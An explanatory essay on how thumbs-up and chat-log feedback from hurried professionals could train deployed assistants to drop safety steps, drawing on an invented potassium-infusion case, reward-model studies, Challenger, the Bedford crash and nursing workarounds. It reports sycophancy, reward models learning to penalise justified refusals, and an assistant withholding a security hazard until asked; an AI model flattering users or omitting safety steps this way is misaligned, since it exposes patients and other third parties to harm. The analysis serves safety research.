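# Feedback from busy practitioners that rewards unsafe shortcuts in deployed assistants

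## How users' reactions train an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that companies keep training after release, partly on users' reactions, such as ratings, accepted suggestions, edits and follow-up messages. Many users are at work and short of time. Some good answers include a safety step, meaning a check, question, warning or pause that takes time but prevents a harm that is usually rare. If hurried users prefer answers without the safety step, training on their reactions could teach the assistant to leave it out for all users.

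In an invented case, a nurse near the end of a night shift asks an assistant how fast to run a potassium infusion, a drip for patients with low blood potassium. The assistant shows two answers side by side, as ChatGPT sometimes does. In Answer A, it gives a maximum rate of 10 millimoles an hour. In Answer B, it gives the same maximum, asks for the patient's latest blood result, and says a second nurse should check the pump before the drip starts. The nurse upvotes Answer A.

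Both of B's additions are ordinary hospital practice. The Royal Hospital for Women's *Potassium* (2023), an Australian clinical rule, requires prescribers to review the patient's blood potassium before each day's new order and two staff to check the pump's rate and volume at the start and at every change. It limits general wards to 10 mmol an hour. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *High-risk medicines standard* (2024), which applies across New South Wales, sets the same limit and also requires an independent check by a second person, with a few exceptions. It lists wrongly programmed pumps among the causes of potassium incidents, which can be fatal. American practice looks a little looser. A guideline on smart pumps that NursingCenter (2022) summarises has two clinicians check the start of selected high-alert infusions, and each facility chooses which ones.

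A's number is right, but it does not protect the patient if the nurse types a different one into the pump. Western Australia's *Intravenous (IV) Potassium Standard* (WA Health, 2025) warns that infusing potassium too fast can kill even when it is properly diluted. The blood result also matters because the right rate depends on it. The FDA's *Potassium Chloride Injection*, the American label for one concentrated product, usually limits the rate to 10 mmol an hour when blood potassium is above 2.5 mmol per litre, but allows up to 40 in urgent cases below 2.0, with continuous heart monitoring. The same label warns that mild or moderate potassium excess often causes no symptoms, although a fatal heart rhythm can develop at any time. A nurse who skips both checks will therefore nearly always see nothing go wrong.

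### From a thumbs-up to a changed assistant

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down adds the conversation, the answer and the reaction to a log, but the next nurse still gets the same assistant. Whether that record is used for training depends on the type of account. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Even after an opt-out, rating an answer can send the whole conversation to training. OpenAI does not train on conversations from business accounts by default, and according to *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, the same default applies to its product for medical staff.

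This narrows the argument considerably, at least for OpenAI's products. The argument applies most directly to a nurse who puts a work question to a personal chatbot, which is a plausible case. In a 2026 survey of 2,240 US nurses by the recruitment firm Incredible Health, reported in EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*, 44% used AI, up from 15% a year earlier. More of them used general chatbots than healthcare tools, and 32% looked up drugs or clinical references. The survey doesn't show how many did so on personal accounts. In another survey, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, half of the respondents said they used tools their employer had not approved because they needed faster workflows. Hurry may therefore be one reason people use the accounts that do feed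 training.

Once the developer has the log, it converts the records into either comparisons, which show that a person chose answer A over answer B, or labels, which rate a single answer as good or bad or on a scale from 1 to 5. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, reports that developers mostly train on comparisons, and that even finely graded ones are often reduced to which answer won. The winning answer may be incorrect, since it only has to look better than the alternative to the person choosing. The reason for the choice is also lost. The nurse may have liked A because it was brief and had no objection to the blood test. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) makes a related criticism of datasets drawn from chat logs, which usually keep one signal per turn, or an aggregate, even though a single message can contain several kinds of feedback.

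The developer next fits a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people will favour. It trains on many rated answers until its scores match users' reactions. The model is useful because it can score answers no user has rated, but this also creates the danger. If answers that ask a question back are repeatedly rated lower, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to questions in general. The nurse's preferences about potassium answers would then affect how the model scores answers to an electrician asking about isolating a circuit. Whether the effect spreads that far has to be measured in each case.

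The final step adjusts the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses according to the reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Developers commonly also keep the assistant close to a reference model, which is the assistant as it was before that round of training. User reactions are normally one reward signal among several, alongside correctness and safety, and their weight matters. OpenAI included thumbs data among the rewards in an April 2025 update that it rolled back within days. In the nurse's case, the quantity to watch is the omission rate, the share of answers that leave out a needed safety step.

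### Whose reactions, and which ones

Users give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, as a judgement. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgement, such as accepting, editing or ignoring a suggestion, or repeating a request. Users seldom rate anything, so developers have a strong reason to use implicit feedback instead. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 online workers over 1,336 questions. With those signals, a reward model predicted the workers' preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% from the text alone. A tired nurse would probably stop reading at the rate, so a system of this sort could learn that people don't read the lines about the second nurse.

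Most of the preference data behind the popular assistants comes instead from professional raters whom developers hire through data companies. These raters work from long written instructions, so a developer can tell them to favour the answer that asks for the blood result. The nurse gets no such instructions, but knows things that no rater does, such as that the blood result came back ten minutes ago and was fine. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who judges the answers should be the same one who wrote the prompt. The concern is sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to please people at the expense of the truth. With feedback from ordinary use, the same person almost always writes the prompt and judges the answer.

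### How conversation logs become training data

Two projects that used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, show both formats in use. The older one, *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), produced comparisons. GPT-4 went through 148,715 conversations and marked each message in which the user showed satisfaction (thanks, praise) or dissatisfaction (a request to revise, a complaint about an error or missing detail). About 13% of the conversations contained either, and dissatisfied messages outnumbered satisfied ones by more than three to one. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want, for example concise and direct answers, and a model wrote a new answer to fit the summary. In one version of the dataset, the answer that had dissatisfied the user became the rejected half of a pair and the new answer the preferred half. The project produced 20,281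 pairs.

If the nurse had received only B and typed "just the rate", the summary would be something like "prefers a direct answer without questions", and the new, preferred answer would look much like A. Shi and colleagues foresaw that some preferences are harmful, such as a taste for explicit content, and told the model writing the new answers that "the response should be safe". That instruction seems unlikely to put a blood test back into an answer that is meant to be short. They also found that GPT-4 tended to pick the answers users had disliked when it judged the pairs without the summaries, and agreed with users only when it had the summaries as a checklist. The data is meant to capture what users wanted, even where a general-purpose judge would have chosen differently, and it does. This is a problem in the potassium case, because the nurse wanted only the rate.

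In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used users' reactions to train an assistant. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, they found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. They discarded the neutral reactions and scored the rest from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, which left about 186,000 labelled answers. They trained a reward model on these answers and used it to retrain Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and training pushed it towards the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Passing remarks that users didn't intend as ratings are evidently enough to change an assistant.

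Peng and colleagues also noticed that users complain when ChatGPT correctly refuses a dangerous request. They had another model look for such complaints and corrected 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the dataset. Then they trained the smaller of their two reward models again without the correction. On a test where the reward model should prefer a proper refusal to a compliant answer, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. (The correction had a price: on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should win, the uncorrected model scored 97.0% and the corrected one 72.0%.)

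Of the chat-log results here, this one is closest to the nurse's case, because users punished a safety behaviour and a tiny number of their complaints made the reward model penalise it. But a refusal denies users what they asked for, whereas B gives the rate and adds half a minute of work, so B should draw fewer complaints. The users were also chatting about any topic, rather than working as professionals caring for a patient. Even so, the correction targeted only justified refusals, so a complaint about B's question would have stayed in the data and counted against B.

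It is not obvious which way such a pipeline would push the potassium answers. A nurse who reads A and closes the window sends no follow-up message, so the exchange gets no label. A nurse who reads B and replies with the blood result would probably count as engaged, which Peng and colleagues score as positive. The direction depends largely on how many nurses answer B's question and how many reply with irritation.

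### The argument in five premises

No study appears to have traced the whole process, from hurried professionals' feedback through training to the assistant's later answers. The argument depends on five premises, each of which could be false.

1. Practitioners under pressure skip safety steps and come to see this as normal. This fails if they drop other things first, such as paperwork or conversation, and protect the checks. It also fails in part if they skip checks but go on regarding each skip as a lapse. The later premises could survive without it, because a nurse who never misses a check may still upvote the shorter answer.

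2. They approve of answers that skip the steps. Approval here means the favourable reaction at the moment of use. Reading B takes only a few seconds more than reading A, and a nurse who cuts corners at the bedside might still rate the fuller answer higher, as the more professional one. The direct test would give practitioners, hurried and unhurried, pairs of answers that differ only in the safety step. If the hurried group favoured B as often as the others did, the premise would be in trouble.

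3. Their approval carries little information about harm that is rare, delayed or falls on someone else. The nurse votes within seconds, and the patient bears the risk over the following hours. The premise is false where users see the result before they react, or where they know the danger well enough that their approval matches their considered judgement, which is what they would say with time to think and knowledge of the consequences. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, offers some support from small models that trained every night on the reactions of simulated users. When the simulated customers could not see whether the model had done the task, 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which the customers had thanked it. In a shopping task where users knew the outcome, the best version of the method kept four of five models close to the results of training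 on the true outcome for two weeks, though they faded later.

4. Training on this approval raises the omission rate. Other reward signals could outweigh it, or the developer could filter the data, or the relevant conversations could sit in business accounts and never enter training. The refusal result in WildReward makes the premise plausible for reward models. It also suggests that a repair can be cheap once a developer knows which complaints to look for.

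5. The assistant's omissions then reinforce the practice. This is what would turn a worse assistant into a loop, with nurses who see fewer reminders skipping more checks and rewarding the shorter answers more often. It is false if practitioners take their habits from elsewhere. On a ward where the rule demands a second nurse, and where the pump's own software flags a dangerous rate, a chatbot's silence about the check may change nothing at all.

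## How skipped safety steps come to seem normal

Premise 1 is that busy people cut corners and after a while stop thinking of it as cutting corners. This change matters for feedback because a nurse who still regards starting a potassium drip alone as a lapse may welcome a reminder to involve a second nurse, but on a ward where everyone does it alone, the same reminder will probably seem a nuisance.

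Normalization of deviance occurs when a group comes to treat a departure from its own safety standard as acceptable because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew.

### Vaughan's account of Challenger

The rubber-like O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets failed on Challenger's last flight, and hot gas burned through. NASA had been finding damaged O-rings after flights for years, and the day before the launch the contractor's engineers had objected that the forecast cold might affect the rings. A presidential commission concluded that managers under schedule pressure had broken NASA's own rules and gone ahead with the launch.

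In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the Challenger case as an example of organisational misconduct. She dropped that idea in the thirteenth month, after checking the three most controversial "violations" against NASA's written procedures and finding that all three complied. For instance, a manager had "waived" a safety constraint before each of the last flights, and the commission took this to mean that NASA had ignored it. In fact, a NASA waiver was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review and allowed an exception.

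Vaughan found that NASA engineers went through the same sequence launch after launch. First, they inspected a returned booster and found damage that the design did not allow for. They treated this as a sign of danger, analysed it, and decided that the risk was acceptable up to a stated limit. When the next mission came back without harm, that limit became a precedent and the new baseline for acceptable risk. The engineers then judged any further damage against it. Vaughan (2006) writes in *NASA Revisited* that NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged rings was routine.

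According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers also tried repairs, such as adding a heat-resistant putty, and these seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Vaughan describes the warnings as hard to read at the time. Several undamaged flights might follow a damaged one, or the damage might have a cause that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, people paid less attention to it. The reviews before each launch did not help much, because day-long arguments at the lowest level had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

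The pattern recurred in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and Vaughan quotes the programme's manager as saying, "We were comfortable with it." The board that investigated Columbia adopted much of Vaughan's explanation, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because she had joined the board's staff and written a chapter of its report.

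Challenger also differs from the nurse's case because NASA's engineers openly accepted damaged hardware and documented that decision. When a nurse skips a check, there is no record, and no one on the ward ever decides that the risk is acceptable. People who borrow the term tend to forget this difference.

Some steps are skipped without coming to seem normal. A nurse who omits the second check during an emergency but does it the next time has broken the rule without changing the standard. A new nurse who has never heard of the two-person rule is ignorant of it, and telling them may be enough. Deliberate risk-taking is also different. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared NASA's launches to Russian roulette, in which the player knows the danger and pulls the trigger anyway. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejects the comparison because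 the engineers' analyses, and the successful flights that followed, had convinced them that it was safe to fly.

People can skip a step on purpose, then, without thinking of it as a gamble. A paper on community pharmacies, *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, defines violations as purposeful but notes that people seldom mean harm by them and sometimes have good intentions. (Whether the rule deserved obedience in the first place is a separate question.)

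### Drift under pressure

*Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* (English and Vincent, 2026) summarises the best-known account of how skipped safety steps come to seem normal in hospitals, by the French safety researcher René Amalberti and colleagues. People in every safety-critical workplace depart a little from written procedures, and they and their managers often see these small departures as efficient. When demand rises or resources shrink but targets stay the same, the departures become larger and more frequent and turn into accepted workarounds. Staff may still know that they are working below standard, and they may return to the procedures if the pressure lifts. If the pressure lasts, the workarounds become entrenched, and the risk becomes invisible where no one sees any harm or no one is in a position to see it.

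Amalberti's group named two states along this path. Under "borderline tolerated conditions of use", work falls slightly below standard, hardly anyone remarks on it, and serious harm occurs occasionally, when several small departures coincide. In the "forbidden space", practice clearly exceeds the limits a well-resourced hospital would accept. English and Vincent illustrate the range with newborn units in poorer countries. At the mild end, staff take vital signs less often from stable babies when the unit is busy. Further along, they miss checks on feeding tube position, and further still, they give treatments without checking the baby's identity. Starting potassium without a second nurse seems closest to the last, because it skips a check in a procedure that can kill.

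This is a viewpoint article and its zones are illustrations, so it doesn't establish how often or how fast wards drift. It also complicates premise 1, because English and Vincent write that staff in the worst conditions often know their workarounds endanger patients. They count this resigned acceptance as a form of normalization too, and list burnout and moral distress among its effects. But a resigned nurse still holds the old standard and has only given up hope of meeting it. Such a nurse might approve of an answer that mentions the second check because it is correct, or might resent it because the ward has too few people to follow it. So premise 1 could be true of that ward without giving premise 2 much support.

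### The control checks at Bedford

Normalization is easier to study where a machine has recorded what people did. On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing all seven people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still to protect them from wind while the aircraft is parked. The manufacturer's checklists tell the crew to release the lock when starting the engines and then move each control through its full range. The pilots did neither, though moving the controls would have shown them that the lock was still on.

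A recorder on board held data from 176 takeoffs, including the last, all flown by the same two pilots. The investigators found that the pilots had not done a complete control check before 98% of the previous 175. Across all 176, the investigators counted two complete checks and 16 partial ones, so on about nine flights in ten the pilots did not move any of the three controls through its full range.

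The two pilots probably knew they were supposed to do the checks. A contract pilot who had flown with the captain several years earlier recalled that he did a complete control check before each flight, though from memory rather than item by item from the list. Both men had passed refresher courses the previous September. The company's manual required them to complete all checklists and made wilful disregard of procedures grounds for dismissal, but the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing this, was one of the two. The company had also passed a safety audit in 2012, but no auditor watched the crew fly. It did not monitor flight data, so it had no way of noticing what the recorder had captured.

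The NTSB attributed the Bedford pilots' habit of skipping checks partly to "procedural drift". Pilots who repeat a check for years without finding a problem may come to think it matters less and turn their effort to other things. Pilots who fly together then come to expect each other to skip it. Big airlines have some protection because they keep pairing pilots with new colleagues, and pilots who don't know each other need a standard procedure to work together, but the Bedford pilots had flown almost exclusively with each other.

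The investigators admitted that they had little hard evidence about motives, because both pilots were dead. Hurry is not an obvious motive, since the aircraft had been standing at Bedford for nearly six hours when the passengers came back. The case is good evidence that skipping a vital check can become a crew's normal practice, but it does little to show that time pressure is the cause.

### What an uneventful record is worth

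On each of the 175 earlier takeoffs, the elevators had moved normally as the aircraft gathered speed, so the lock was off every time. The check the pilots had been skipping would have found nothing. They could have learned from those takeoffs that they usually remembered to release the lock, but not what would happen on the night they forgot.

Suppose that starting a potassium drip without the second check causes harm once in 2,000 times, a figure invented for this example. Each skip then has a 0.9995 probability of causing no harm. If the skips are independent, roughly nine in ten nurses who have skipped the check 200 times will have caused no harm (0.9995^200 ≈ 0.905).

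A clean record should barely change how risky one of those nurses thinks a skip is. Suppose the nurse initially thought the risk was equally likely to be 1 in 2,000 or zero. A clean record is certain if the risk is zero and has a probability of 0.905 if it is 1 in 2,000. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the probability that the risk is 1 in 2,000 falls from 50% to 0.905 / (0.905 + 1), or about 47.5%. The nurse's estimate of the risk in the next skip should therefore fall from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 4,200.

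A much longer record does tell the nurse something:

| Skips without harm | Chance of such a record if the risk is 1 in 2,000 | Probability still due to "1 in 2,000", from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 47.5% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 37% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 8% |

Few individuals get that far, but a hospital can. Fifty nurses with 200 skips each make 10,000 skips, which should harm about five patients, and anyone who pooled the records would almost certainly see it. About 45 of the nurses would still have no harm on their own records. These numbers also assume that nurses hear of every harm, which is optimistic because patients move wards and shifts end. If nurses heard of only half the cases, 95% of them would have records that looked clean, and given such a record, the probability of the dangerous possibility would still be just under 49%.

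Nurses learn much more from doing the check than from skipping it. A second nurse who finds a mistyped rate learns something about how often people mistype rates, without any patient being harmed. A nurse who skips the check loses the main evidence that could show it was needed.

People nevertheless take an uneventful record as proof of safety. NASA's engineers at least had analyses as well as successful flights. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who sees the same mistake in the AI industry. He describes companies that let AI systems take consequential actions based on text that an attacker could have written. Mostly nothing goes wrong, and the companies relax their human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger argues from observation, not measurement, but the table shows that the inference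 he describes is weak.

### Is the label only hindsight?

A sceptic can find the strongest support in Vaughan's own research. She found that conduct outsiders called deviant after the accident had been normal, and within the rules, for the people involved. If the same conduct becomes "deviance" only once the shuttle has exploded, the word seems to add nothing to the fact of the explosion. Departures from procedure are also common, so anyone who works backwards from a crash can expect to find some. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, of which 49% involved at least one intentional departure from procedure.

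Studies of healthcare often work backwards from accidents. In the opinion paper *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara (2024) call it a seemingly universal truth that early warning signals come to light after major accidents. A sceptic would answer that nobody looks for them after an uneventful year. The paper also cites cases in which people spoke up beforehand. In Bristol, several whistleblowers had raised concerns about children's heart surgery before the official investigation, and no one acted on them. Such cases weaken the sceptic's objection a little, although staff presumably also raise plenty of concerns that no accident follows.

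A better reply is to set the standard first and then count deviations from it, regardless of outcome. After Bedford, the investigators asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to do this for flight-control checks. The NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types, from 2013 to 2015. Crews made an incomplete check before 22,458 of these flights and no valid check before another 2,923, together 17.66% of the total. Hindsight did not affect this count, because the manufacturers had set the requirement in advance and the analysts did not select flights by outcome.

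The Bedford crash, which killed seven people, fell in the middle of the period, so compliance can be compared before and after it. The share of flights with no check at all fell from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% after it. The rate of incomplete checks did not change significantly. Overall non-compliance averaged 17.66% up to the release of the investigators' final report, and 17.58% in the three months after it. One explanation is that other crews judged the risk by their own records, which were still clean.

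These numbers are limited in two ways. Only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a flight-data programme, and those operators were probably among the more careful. The recorders also show what crews did, but not whether they thought it acceptable. The NTSB had suggested that the Bedford pilots might not be outliers, but these figures make them look unusual. The Bedford pilots omitted the check entirely on about 90% of flights, compared with 2% in the wider sample.

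The objection applies to diagnosing normalization from an accident alone, but it has little force against a rate measured in advance. Hospitals have a comparable figure for how often doctors override drug-safety alerts. After each round of training, a developer could likewise measure how often an assistant omits safety steps, before anyone is hurt.

### Do assistants help to set the norm?

Neither pilot at Bedford called for the check, and each could take the other's silence as agreement. Under Premise 5, an assistant would have a similar influence, because people who work with it every day would come to treat whatever it leaves out as unnecessary.

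Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software developers about security and then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini. The developers chose among three realistic tasks, each with a security issue that the instructions did not mention. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request (one passage of the paper says 12 did not), although they had just been interviewed about it. Only two caught a problem. One noticed that the assistant's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other finished the task and then asked whether any security concerns remained, and the assistant came up with a kind of attack the developer had not thought of. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that had unaddressed flaws.

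The second developer's session is the most suggestive evidence for premise 5, since the assistant could identify the hazard but didn't mention it until someone asked. Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers who use assistants now tend to think about security when they review code, whereas they used to think about it while writing code.

These findings fall well short of establishing premise 5. The study had no group working without AI, so the developers might have forgotten security just as often on their own. Each took part in only one session, and norms take time to form. The participants disagreed about whether assistants had made them less careful. One said, "I become lazy with AI tools", while another was satisfied with the code in the session but said he would not be in his actual job. No one tested whether users' approval had taught the assistant to leave security out.

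Two earlier experiments that Bappy and colleagues cite come somewhat closer to testing Premise 5. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than developers without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Serafini and colleagues found that security prompts and warnings made developers less likely to use insecure code from an AI. What an assistant displays evidently affects what people do during a task, but Premise 5 also requires the effect to last after the task and spread to colleagues.

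An omission may also change habits more slowly than a warning does. Nobody notices a missing line about the second nurse unless they expected it, so its absence could weaken the habit only by failing to remind people of it.

A direct test of premise 5 would randomly assign similar wards one of two versions of an assistant for several months, one that mentions the second check and one that does not. The researchers would count how often a second nurse came to the pump, both during the trial and after removing the assistant, to see whether the habit lasted. They would need observers or equipment logs, because formal tests can miss steps that people skip in routine work. The 2012 audit of the Bedford pilots' company accepted that annual simulator tests verified proper checklist use, but the aircraft's recorder later showed almost no complete control checks.

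## When a workaround is unsafe and when the rule is wrong

The Bedford pilots kept skipping a check that would have shown them their controls were locked, and nobody would want an assistant to leave out a step like that. But people at work also skip steps that take time and protect no one, and an assistant that learned from its users to drop those would be a better assistant. Training on approval is dangerous only when users dislike steps that matter, and the fact that someone skipped a step doesn't show whether it mattered.

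### What counts as a workaround

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies of how nurses depart from procedure. Only 17 of the studies defined "workaround", so the reviewers wrote their own definition. A workaround is behaviour that may differ from an organisation's prescribed or intended procedure, and that gets round or temporarily fixes an obstacle so that the person can reach a goal or reach it more easily.

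The obstacle may be real or perceived, and may be as ordinary as the time a step takes. The reviewers counted skipping the check of a patient's identity band as a workaround when the check would delay the medicine. By that standard, a nurse who starts a potassium drip alone because no colleague is free is also using a workaround.

The definition is neutral about results, and it differs from three ideas that people often mix up with it. An error is unintended: a nurse who means to enter 10 and enters 100 has made an error, whereas a nurse who skips the second check has chosen to. A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule. Many workarounds are violations, but stealing drugs breaks a rule without getting round any obstacle to the work, and a nurse who writes a list on paper because the computer has frozen may be breaking no rule at all. An improvement changes the procedure for everyone, ideally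 after someone has examined it, while a workaround leaves the obstacle in place for the next nurse. (Hospitals do sometimes adopt a workaround as official practice, and then it has become an improvement, or at least a rule.)

The word people use for an act affects how they judge it. Debono and colleagues describe two studies in which healthcare workers and members of the public considered protocol violations inappropriate whatever happened to the patient, but judged improvisations by how the patient fared. A nurse who sees skipping the second check as improvisation will therefore judge it by the outcome, which is nearly always fine.

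### The reasons nurses give

The reviewed studies trace workarounds to short staffing, heavy workloads, missing supplies and technology that doesn't fit the way a ward runs. One of the most common motives was getting care to patients on time. Some nurses guessed at an unclear order because they were afraid of bothering the doctor, and some took pride in solving problems alone. One said, "Working around problems is just part of my job." Laziness came up in only one study, where a participant offered it as an explanation.

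The reviewers found much less about what happens to patients. One study linked skipped identity checks to errors in giving intravenous drugs. Others measured lost nursing time or injuries to staff. None measured a benefit to patient safety, although several suggested one. Most claims of harm or benefit were conjecture.

Later interviews give nurses' reasons for using workarounds but don't measure the outcomes. For *Nurses' perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice*, Bianchi and Ghirotto (2021) interviewed 16 nurses at one Swiss hospital, who felt that they could do what they regarded as their real work only in the time they saved on procedures. One nurse, explaining why she or he skipped parts of a protocol, said that "thirty seconds seems nothing, but it's a lot of time". Answer B would take the nurse with the potassium drip about that long.

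*I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) draws on 46 interviews, seven focus groups and a researcher's observation of all or part of 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals. The software's design affected how nurses felt. At one hospital, an alert appeared beside the name of every patient whose medicine was overdue, where colleagues could see it, and nurses took it as a sign that they had failed. At the other, the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and nurses treated it as a reminder. To avoid running late, nurses at both hospitals lined up several patients' medicines in cups marked with bed numbers, which saves trips but makes it easier to give a patient the wrong cup.

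Nurses also had motives other than hurry. Some drugs required two nurses at the bedside, and colleagues sometimes signed for the second check without going there. One nurse took this as a mark of trust, "a kind of validation". Another said in an interview that they never used workarounds, although the researcher had seen them do so. The same nurse then agreed in a focus group that workarounds were a normal part of the job. Interviews alone probably understate how common workarounds are.

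### Barcode scanning

Barcode scanning shows how one safety step can lead to many workarounds. A nurse scans the barcode on a medicine and then the patient's wristband, and a computer raises an alert if they don't match the patient's prescriptions. The nurse can correct the mistake or override the alert and enter a reason. The nurse can also override the system when a barcode won't scan.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied such systems at five American hospitals. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of possible failures, and examined a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and sorted them into three groups:

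- Nurses left out steps. They gave a drug without scanning the patient, for example, or the second nurse confirmed a high-risk drug without looking at it.
- They did steps in the wrong order, such as recording a tablet as taken before the patient had swallowed it.
- They added steps that no one had authorised. Some stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts or their own belt rings and scanned those. Others muted the alarms so as not to disturb patients.

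Koppel and colleagues listed 31 causes, most of them mundane, including dead batteries, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, package barcodes covered by labels reminding staff to scan, and computer carts too big for the room. A nurse who left the cart in the corridor could not see an alert that the drug was for another patient.

Nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient identifications. For about 24,600 of the roughly 31,800 medicine overrides, the only recorded reason was that the barcode would not scan. Koppel and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure how common workarounds were. A nurse who scans a copied wristband on a doorjamb triggers no override, so the record looks the same as if the nurse had scanned the patient.

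The scans did catch mistakes. Over one year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts about a wrong drug or patient apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. Koppel and colleagues did not study harm, so they could not say which workarounds injured anyone. They concluded that hospitals should make the policy easier to follow than to bypass, and that more rules might not help. The 2025 review *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* still lists missing barcodes, interruptions and a poor fit with clinical work as obstacles.

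### The case for the practitioner

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is how the people who write procedures think a job goes, from work as done. On the imagined ward, the scanner works, a colleague is free, and only one patient needs attention at a time. A nurse told Debono and colleagues that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous drug, "the patients would die from not getting their medications", but that a second person always went for certain complex or dangerous drugs. The nurse was reserving a check that the ward could not do every time for the drugs that posed the greatest danger.

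Some steps may protect hardly anyone even when staff perform them. Debono and colleagues cite research indicating that double-checking at the bedside adds little safety unless the two nurses check independently. This complicates the potassium example. The New South Wales standard asks for an independent check, but a tired colleague who only glances at the pump before signing has not made one. If that is what usually happens on the ward, the nurse who prefers Answer A gives up little protection.

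Following a rule can also do harm. *Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?* (Clark, Lawton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 papers and found reports of unintended consequences from both following standards and departing from them. A second check that delays a drug can make the patient less safe. In a Japanese study in the review, 73% of physicians had worked around a restriction on concentrated potassium by moving it from prefilled syringes into empty ones when they thought effective care required it. Another review, *Factors contributing to healthcare professionals’ adaptive capacity with hospital standardization*, cites physicians who used more concentrated drugs than guidelines recommended to prevent a fatal heart rhythm. The Australian nurses sometimes left the computer trolley outside an infected patient's room, which weakened the identity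 check but avoided carrying the infection to the next bed.

These examples fit a school of thought called Safety-II, which defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. Its proponents contrast it with an older approach they call Safety-I, which defines safety as the absence of failures and treats departures from procedure as threats. They argue that variation is not risky in itself, and that things go right because people keep adjusting to broken equipment, conflicting rules and patients who don't match the protocol. They therefore want researchers to study ordinary successful work as well as accidents. Someone who holds this view could welcome training assistants on users' reactions, since those reactions might contain knowledge that the rulebook lacks.

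The evidence that workarounds benefit patients is weaker than the argument for them. In six of the papers that Clark and colleagues reviewed, people thought that workarounds helped patients more often than they hurt them, while four papers described harm to patients. But these views were perceptions rather than measured outcomes, and the review included only papers that took a Safety-II perspective. Clark and colleagues call the implications for safety equivocal.

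### What local experience cannot show

The main reply to Safety-II is that the people doing the work cannot see rare harm. Bianchi and Ghirotto found that nurses decided whether to follow a step partly by the consequences they expected or had seen. One doubted that anything serious would happen if staff didn't disinfect their hands each time they touched a meal tray. The nurse could be right but would have trouble knowing, because an infection would appear days later and nobody would trace it to a tray. Experience does teach people when they can see their mistakes, and another nurse in the study had become more careful after making some.

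A nurse who skips a scan, like one who starts potassium alone, usually sees no harm to learn from, since only about four scans in 1,000 lead anyone to change anything. In *Why digital health fails silently* (2026), Jabin adds that workarounds can hide the weakness that made them necessary. Care continues, managers hear of no problem, and the harm may surface later in another department, after the workaround has become normal. The paper is theoretical and draws on incident reports, so it explains how this could happen but doesn't show how often it does.

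A defender of Safety-II can answer that rule-writers also miss some harms. A hospital's incident records may include a patient who received the wrong drug, but are less likely to include one whose treatment was late because two nurses were at another bedside.

Whether to trust a practitioner's shortcut depends on what kind of fact it rests on. The nurse knows that the blood result is on the screen, the scanner isn't working and the patient in the next bed is getting worse. A policy can't include these details. But only pooled records can show how often people mistype pump rates, and twenty years at the bedside is weak evidence on that question.

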